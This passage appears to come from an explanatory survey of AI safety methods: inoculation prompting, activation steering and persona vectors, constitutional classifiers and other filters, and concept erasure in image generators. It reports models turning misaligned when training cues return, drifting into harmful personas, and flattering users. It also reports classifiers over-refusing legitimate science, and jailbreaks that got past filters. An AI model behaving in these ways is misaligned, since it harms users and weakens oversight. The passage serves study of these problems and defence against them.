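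The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better. The rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, which is still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

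An inoculation instruction used in training can become a cue for the unwanted behaviour. After training on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as those answers. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely prevented this in nine of ten training runs. But when the instruction was put back in the prompt, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it brought the persona back.

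Such cues were weaker when the model wrote its own training answers and when the answers included written reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly. With the inoculation prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% when the training answers came from a model that did not reason first, and 3.1% when they included written reasoning.

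These differences may explain why inoculation has worked better at Anthropic, where models learn from their own reasoning and answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. But the tests behind that figure did not include the inoculation prompt, so they do not show whether the prompt had become a cue.

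Researchers are looking for ways to remove the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes further training that teaches the model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gives without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented token as the cue, but every prompt containing that token still increased misalignment. For now, developers who use inoculation or mix in safety data should also test the model with prompts that resemble the harmful training examples and with the inoculation prompt, if they used one.

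## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and, unlike fine-tuning, leaves its weights unchanged. An operator can therefore adjust the strength of the steering for each answer or switch it off. Researchers often steer a model to find out what a direction in its activations does, but developers can also use steering to control a finished model. The main alternative is a written instruction in the prompt, which is simpler and usually works at least as well.

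### Making a steering vector

The usual method, called difference in means, needs one set of texts that show a trait and another set that do not. Researchers run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

As the model writes, they replace its activation $h$ at that layer with

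$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and later layers treat the first as humour and the second as relevance to the question. Two humorous answers have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two plain answers have (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is therefore (3, −1). Adding multiples of it to the activation (2, 3) gives:

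| α | New activation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | A plain answer |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | Some humour |
| 1 | (5, 2) | As humorous as the examples, but less relevant |
| 4 | (14, −1) | Off-topic or incoherent text |

Relevance falls because the humorous examples happened to be less relevant, and the subtraction captures every difference between the two sets. A further problem at $\alpha = 4$ is that the humour value is more than twice as high as in any example, so the later layers receive an input unlike those they were trained on.

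Real models show the same trade-off. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that with every method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's request. At earlier layers, it eventually weakened the target concept too. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the best overall scores at moderate strengths.

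### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, which software builds from a written description of the trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and applied it to traits such as humour, apathy and sycophancy. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe how they used it:

1. The software generates 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. It also generates five instructions that bring out the trait and five that bring out its opposite.
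2. The model answers each of the first 20 questions ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers with the trait and 1,000 without.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the software discards those that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction.
4. The software averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vector to monitor a model for unwanted changes. The projection of an activation onto the vector, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, measures how far the model has moved towards the trait. In the toy example, the projection is 0.9 for the plain activation (2, 3) and 4.1 for the humorous one (5, 2). A developer can track this number during a conversation, or compare its average before and after fine-tuning.

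*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character it is playing. A vector built from the default assistant's answers may therefore measure the trait less reliably as the model drifts away from that character, which is when developers most need the measurement.

If fine-tuning has already strengthened a trait, a developer can subtract the vector whenever the model runs. This correction has to stay on permanently, so any side effects persist too. Vetter and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment in a similar way, using single features.

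Preventative steering tries to avoid this by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose the training examples require a humour value of 5 and the model starts at 2. If steering supplies the missing 3, the weights need to change little to fit the examples. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with an instruction instead of a vector.

*Inoculation Adapters* tested preventative steering in nine experiments, each using training data that showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one, the model was meant to learn to write in capitals but not to flatter. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods. Preventative steering also worked in two of the three experiments where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait before training, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods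 in those three.

The study's own method did somewhat better on average. It trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them during fine-tuning and then removes them. The results varied so much between experiments that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data before training on it. They project the dataset's answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts onto a trait's vector, then compare the two averages. If the dataset's average is much higher, training on it will probably strengthen the trait. Developers can make the same comparison for single examples to find which ones to inspect or remove.

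### Which traits respond to steering

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) builds vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scores how strongly the answers show each trait, from 0 to 100. The paper calls a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it scores below 70 without steering and steering adds at least 10.

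In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 were natural. The method did not work on the rest. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models, so steering could add little. The largest gains were in traits that the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up.

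The team also steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, trying all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other badly, but this never happened when one of the two was natural. A developer who combines several vectors therefore has to test the combination, even if each vector works well alone. In these experiments, gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers as well as Qwen's. Its scores showed similar trends to those of an OpenAI model on the three traits the team checked.

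Models seem to acquire these directions long before they are trained as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in the pretraining of the open model OLMo 3 7B and still steer the finished model.

### The assistant direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the helpful assistant. They had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, from editor and jester to ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers for each. For each model, they averaged the activations for each character it played convincingly, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's normal answers. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, points from the characters towards the default assistant.

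The team used the axis to study how models drift during long conversations. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The models being studied stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Practical requests, such as one for a checklist, kept the models near the assistant end.

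Distance from the assistant persona is a useful warning sign but does not prove that anything is wrong. Models gave more harmful answers when they were further from it, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the models gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis, a method they call activation capping:

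$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1. For example, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ be 5. The activation (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4, so it stays the same. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, so the formula adds 2.4 times $v$ and produces (4.44, 2.92), whose projection is 5. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does nothing while the projection stays within the allowed range.

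They tried several limits and chose the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded answers, which is close to the average for the normal assistant. They applied the limit at eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

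Capping has a large benefit and almost no measured downside, but many jailbreaks still succeed. Without capping, they worked 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction means at least a quarter of all attempts still work. The team also chose the layers and the limit using the same tests, so the gain may be smaller on new attacks.

Capping also helped when the team replayed a few long conversations with the same user messages. In one, the user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. The original Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version responded more cautiously.

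None of the models was among the most capable available, and none used written reasoning. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal answers in another language fall below the English limit, capping will alter them unnecessarily.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

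An operator who wants more humour can ask for it in the prompt instead of changing the model's activations. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using two small Gemma models. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept, on relevance to the request and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

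| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Difference in means did badly at steering even though it was the best method for detecting the concepts, with an AUROC of 0.942. As with truth probes, a direction that works for detecting a concept may have little effect on what the model writes.

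*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to select and name the features, and steering with those features worked nearly as well as LoRA. That is a big improvement, but LoRA itself worked much less well than the written instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte found one reason why simple vectors do worse. An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength for each token:

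$$h' = h + \alpha \, \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ until the steered activations resemble those an instruction produces. Applied at every layer, this method scored 0.871 on AxBench with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. With the larger model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

They also compared methods on three of the original persona-vector traits, including sycophancy, using steering strengths that kept the answers as coherent as those from instructing the model in the prompt. Ordinary persona vectors scored 29–35 out of 100 for showing the trait, while instructions scored 72–96. The new method beat instructions by about one point on two models and by 12 points on the third.

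Steering can also be too blunt for precise requests. Xu and colleagues tested targets at three levels of detail. These are the overall scores, from 0 to 4, for features of language in Gemma 2 9B:

| Target | No steering | Difference in means | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general tendency, such as more redundancy | 1.38 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| A way of doing it, such as immediate paraphrase | 1.14 | 2.78 | 3.03 |
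| Exact wording, such as including "(i.e.," | 0.15 | 0.14 | 3.21 |

The vector did slightly better than the instruction on the general tendency but had no effect on exact wording. This may partly explain the poor results on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow.

An operator can also combine prompting with steering. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions on four models, prompting alone achieved 62–86% accuracy. Adding token-specific steering at one layer raised this to 83–93%, though the answers became less coherent in most of the models.

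### Side effects and uneven results

AxBench checks only whether answers stay relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. No activation method brought out the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without doing more damage elsewhere.

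Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but eleven other measures fell by an average of 12% of their range. The method does have an advantage on AxBench, but that benchmark leaves out much of this decline.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss, which suggests that the vector's direction also represents other concepts, as in the toy example.

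Steering can do more damage when users write in another language. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference in means, the smaller model showed the target concept as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Overall, the method was only 46% as beneficial as in English, while written instructions were just as beneficial as in English.

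Results also vary between prompts in the same language. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector worked on some inputs but failed on others or had the opposite effect. A good average can hide such reversals, so developers need to check the results for each prompt.

Users of a closed model cannot steer it unless the provider offers steering as a service, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave out a steering vector or activation limit that its developer recommends. Steering is therefore most useful to a company that runs the model itself and wants a safeguard that users can't override simply by prompting.

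## Filtering prompts and answers

A company that runs a model can also check its prompts and answers with a separate program. This filter doesn't change the model, so the company can update the filter without retraining the model.

### The path of a message

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why people must not mix bleach and ammonia. One classifier reads the question and estimates how likely it is to break the company's rules. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model starts to answer. Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing, so after each token a second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after the first four tokens are 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the text stops at the fourth token, but the user has already seen the first three.

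The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer and show a standard refusal. An operator could instead have a model rewrite the answer, but would have to hold back the text until the rewrite was ready. The operator can also pass the message to a more accurate classifier or a human reviewer. Anthropic sends flagged requests for its Claude Fable 5 model to a weaker model, which answers instead. For Claude Opus 5, the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

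A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### From word lists to probes

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It works well when an unwanted output always contains the same word. A list could have caught every mention of goblins, for example, though OpenAI used an instruction in the prompt instead. Abuse is harder to catch with a list. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a published list of offensive words on English sentences. It flagged 53% of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech and missed 61% of hateful sentences that had no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. When they kept very common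 words in the list, false flags rose to 70% and misses fell to 46%.

A filter can also be a classifier trained on labelled examples. Many of these classifiers are small language models, called guard models, and most guard models have fixed categories of harm. Among those listed in *TRACE* (2026), Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard have fixed categories, while NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard accept categories that the operator defines.

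An operator can also give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask it whether a message breaks the policy. The operator can then change the rules just by editing the text. But in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained for the task blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and used less compute than three prompted versions of a larger model.

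A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

A probe's average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of prompt. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which follows activations from layer to layer, wrongly flagged an average of 1.1–1.4% of prompts across seven harmless test sets. It flagged none in the code and school maths sets, but 3–6% in a set of general instructions.

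### Why most flagged messages are harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Passed | 5 | about 9,994,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged messages are harmful, even though the filter rarely makes a mistake on any one message. With $p$ for the share of messages that are harmful, $s$ for the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ for its false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct is

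$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

At a false-flag rate of 1.2%, the same filter would flag about 120,000 harmless messages while catching the same 95 harmful ones. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one in every 105,000 harmless messages.

A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. It may justify a second check, or even a refusal if the possible harm is severe, but not a ban. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, and Anthropic has suggested investigating users who keep triggering its filters. But a toxicologist doing legitimate work could also trigger a chemical-weapons filter every day.

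Users are also more likely to notice false flags than the 0.05% rate suggests. If false flags were random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 39% chance of getting at least one. In practice, they are concentrated among people whose work resembles the forbidden subject, so the rate can be high for chemists or security engineers even when the average across all users is low.

### Constitutional classifiers

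Anthropic announced its constitutional classifiers in February 2025 as a defence against universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The constitution in the name is a list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemistry, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. Sharma and colleagues used it to train the filters in three steps:

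1. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each kind of content.
2. Software varied these examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them.
3. The team fine-tuned one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers, adding ordinary harmless examples to limit false flags.

Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

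Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes tests of a more practical version on 10,000 artificial attacks. The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with them took 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

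The team had discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% does not describe ordinary harmful requests. The 4.4% also may not hold against people who keep adapting their attacks. In a week-long public trial, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the system. Four of them got through all eight questions, none within the first five days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Participants had instant feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not change the filters during the trial.

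### Reading the answer together with the conversation

The 2025 system judged prompts and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless without the user's prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an exchange classifier, which repeatedly checks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. This increased the computation needed for filtering by about 50%.

To reduce compute, a lighter classifier checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier. Since a flag from the first classifier leads to another check and not to a refusal, its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all attacks. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic.

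In the final system, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of messages to a second check. Out of 10 million messages, about 550,000 would get the second check, and the system would refuse about 5,000.

The team made two changes to the probe's training so that it could judge unfinished answers. The first was to average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen each score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% chance of harm. The token that scores 8 would have given more than 99.9% by itself.

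The second change deals with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. The training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag the innocent beginning too. The team instead weighted the loss at each position by the softmax of the averaged scores, with a temperature of 1. If an innocent position scores −3 and a harmful one scores 3, their weights are 0.2% and 99.8%, so the innocent position has little effect on the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

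The probe caught attacks almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless science questions more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for exchanges that reach the second stage.

### What the savings are measured against

| System | Compute for filtering (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attacks | Traffic refused |
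|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that used the most. The final system uses about 8 times less compute than the two-stage version without a probe and about 29 times less than the 2025 design. These figures cover only the filtering. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model itself, while the first generation added 23.7%.

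The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The final rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, was 0.05%, about a third below the 0.073% listed in the table for the 2025 design. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it compares the final rate with the 0.38 points of 2025, which came from a small sample.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious failure, an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The 2025 design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally robust, the newer one would do at least this well about 15% of the time, so the evidence that it is more robust is suggestive but not strong. Expert testers outside the main programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage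 version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Stricter filters for more capable models

Anthropic accepted many more false flags when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It set the filters to catch requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. (A session can contain many messages, so this is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.) Anthropic later published the policy behind its cybersecurity filter:

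| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks for a security test | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

Amazon researchers soon found a way past this filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

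The filter initially blocked almost everything in biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6% in independent testing with the filters on.

Anthropic then rewrote the biology constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. The filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

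Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of the models released that September could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Anthropic, the filters on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### How other filters perform

The same family of filters can score very well on one test and poorly on another. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but they also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical ones, respectively. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

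*ExpGuard* (2026) reports much worse results for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. On average across six public benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 missed 26.8% of harmful prompts and ShieldGemma missed 38.4%. They missed more of the harmful answers, 43.3% and 55.3% respectively. Llama Guard 3's miss rate for prompts ranged from 2.1% on one benchmark to 50% on another, so developers have to test a filter on messages like those their own users send.

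Mistakes in the test labels can also distort the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an open constitutional classifier missed 9.5% of harmful examples on an English benchmark, but only 3.1% after its developers cleaned the test data.

### Errors across languages and groups

Sabadin and colleagues also compared filters across 11 languages. They measured how well each one ranked hateful sentences without offensive words above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. These are the AUROCs for three guard models, with the average accuracy of native speakers on the two kinds of sentence:

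| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better in nine languages but barely improved in Arabic and Hindi, where they stayed close to chance, even though PolyGuard's training had included both. The French result is less impressive than it looks, because native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful.

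A filter can have a low false-flag rate in a language simply because it processes that language poorly. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences and missed 16% of the hateful ones.

These sentences are deliberately difficult, and the guard models are mainly meant for judging requests to a chatbot, not moderating hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation systems, but their statistics are careful. They point out that if ten languages had identical 10% error rates, testing 100 examples in each would produce a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst by chance. The guard models' gaps in missed hate were larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the gaps in false flags for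 PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard.

The models' own refusals vary less predictably across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

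Classifiers also make more errors on some speakers of a language than on others. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. More data would not necessarily fix this, because the people who labelled the training examples showed the same bias. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told the writer's likely dialect. In a 2021 test, four classifiers classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but wrongly flagged most sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group.

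*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that word lists have a similar effect on whole subjects, suppressing harmless writing by sex educators and gay people, along with ordinary mentions of identities and body parts.

### What a filter cannot recognise

Such filters can't detect a plausible false statement, because nothing in its wording marks it as false. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each looked like a correct answer. A program could catch the error only by comparing the answer with the correct date, and this kind of fact-checking takes far more work than recognising a forbidden topic.

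Sometimes the harm in a message depends on who sends it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message telling a child, "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. A filter that receives only the text has to treat both messages alike.

Other problems are visible only across many answers. If a model suggested slightly lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men, each suggestion could look reasonable on its own. To find the difference, a developer would have to compare answers to matched prompts. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot do this.

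## Controlling image, video and voice generators

Developers of image generators can intervene at much the same points as developers of language models, from the training data to a filter on the output. But a list of forbidden subjects can't catch every harmful image, because the harm can depend on how the image was made. A picture of someone in a bikini is usually harmless, but not if a stranger generated it from that person's work portrait.

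### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. At noise level $t$ the noisy picture is

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

where $x_0$ is the original and $\epsilon$ is the noise. As $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Training minimises the squared difference between $\epsilon$ and the network's prediction, which depends on $x_t$, $t$ and the caption.

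Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, $a_t$ is 0.8, $b_t$ is 0.6 and the noise is 1. The noisy pixel is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, we can recover the original value as (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise. The first predictions are very rough, so it removes only a little noise at a time, often over about 50 steps. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

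A method called classifier-free guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the generator exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values give pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

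Suppose a prediction has only two numbers, one for beach scenery and one for nudity. The prediction is (0.2, 0.1) without a prompt and (0.3, 0.2) for "a woman on a beach", because some beach photos in the training data show nudity. At $w = 5$, guidance changes the prediction for the prompt to (0.7, 0.6), which exaggerates both the beach scenery and the nudity.

### Why a harmless prompt can give an unwanted picture

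As the toy example shows, a generator adds whatever tends to accompany the prompt's words in the training data. Researchers therefore test generators on prompts that don't name nudity but may still lead to it. For instance, *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) used prompts from a collection called I2P to generate 4,703 test images.

Guidance can also exaggerate stereotypes. In the ideal case, it samples pictures in proportion to

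$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ without a prompt and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that it has caption $c$. Suppose men and women are equally common in the training data, but 80% of the pictures captioned "a nurse" show women. The caption is then four times as likely for a picture of a woman. At $w = 1$ the generator draws women 80% of the time. At $w = 2$ the ratio becomes 16 to 1, or 94%, and at $w = 3$ it is 64 to 1, or 98%. Real generators follow this formula only approximately.

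Generators copy training examples they have memorised, and repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, as it does with text. When prompted with the caption of a memorised picture, a generator may produce nearly the same picture from any starting noise.

### Where developers can intervene

Before training, developers can remove unwanted pictures with a classifier, much as they filter text, and delete duplicates so the generator is less likely to copy its training images. But a generator can combine things it learned separately, so filtering does not prevent every unsafe picture. A filter for sexual images may also remove more pictures of women than of men, which can create a new imbalance in the training data.

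A prompt checker can stop explicit requests before the generator runs, but it doesn't stop harmless prompts that lead to unwanted pictures. If users can upload photos to edit, the checker also has to consider the photo and the instruction together.

Developers can also guide the generator away from a concept. This takes a third prediction, $\epsilon_s$, for a prompt that names the concept:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,\big[(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

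In the toy example, if the prediction for "nudity" is (0.2, 0.3) and $\mu$ is 0.5, the result changes from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.1). This leaves the beach value unchanged and returns the nudity value to its level without a prompt. In a real generator the concepts overlap, so strong guidance away from nudity may also alter swimwear or skin.

Finally, an image checker can examine the finished picture. One common design converts the picture into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if any match is too close. This catches unwanted pictures whatever the prompt was, but the checker cannot determine from the picture alone whether the person in it exists or agreed to be shown that way.

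Because anyone who downloads a generator can switch off these safeguards, concept erasure changes the weights instead, which makes the protection harder to remove.

### Erasing a concept, step by step

A well-known method from 2023, Erased Stable Diffusion, uses the generator's own predictions and needs no example pictures. To erase "nudity", it repeats these steps:

1. Make two copies of the generator, one to train and one to keep unchanged.
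2. Have the copy in training partly generate a picture from the prompt "nudity", stopping at a random noise level.
3. Run the unchanged copy on this noisy picture, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_s$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$).
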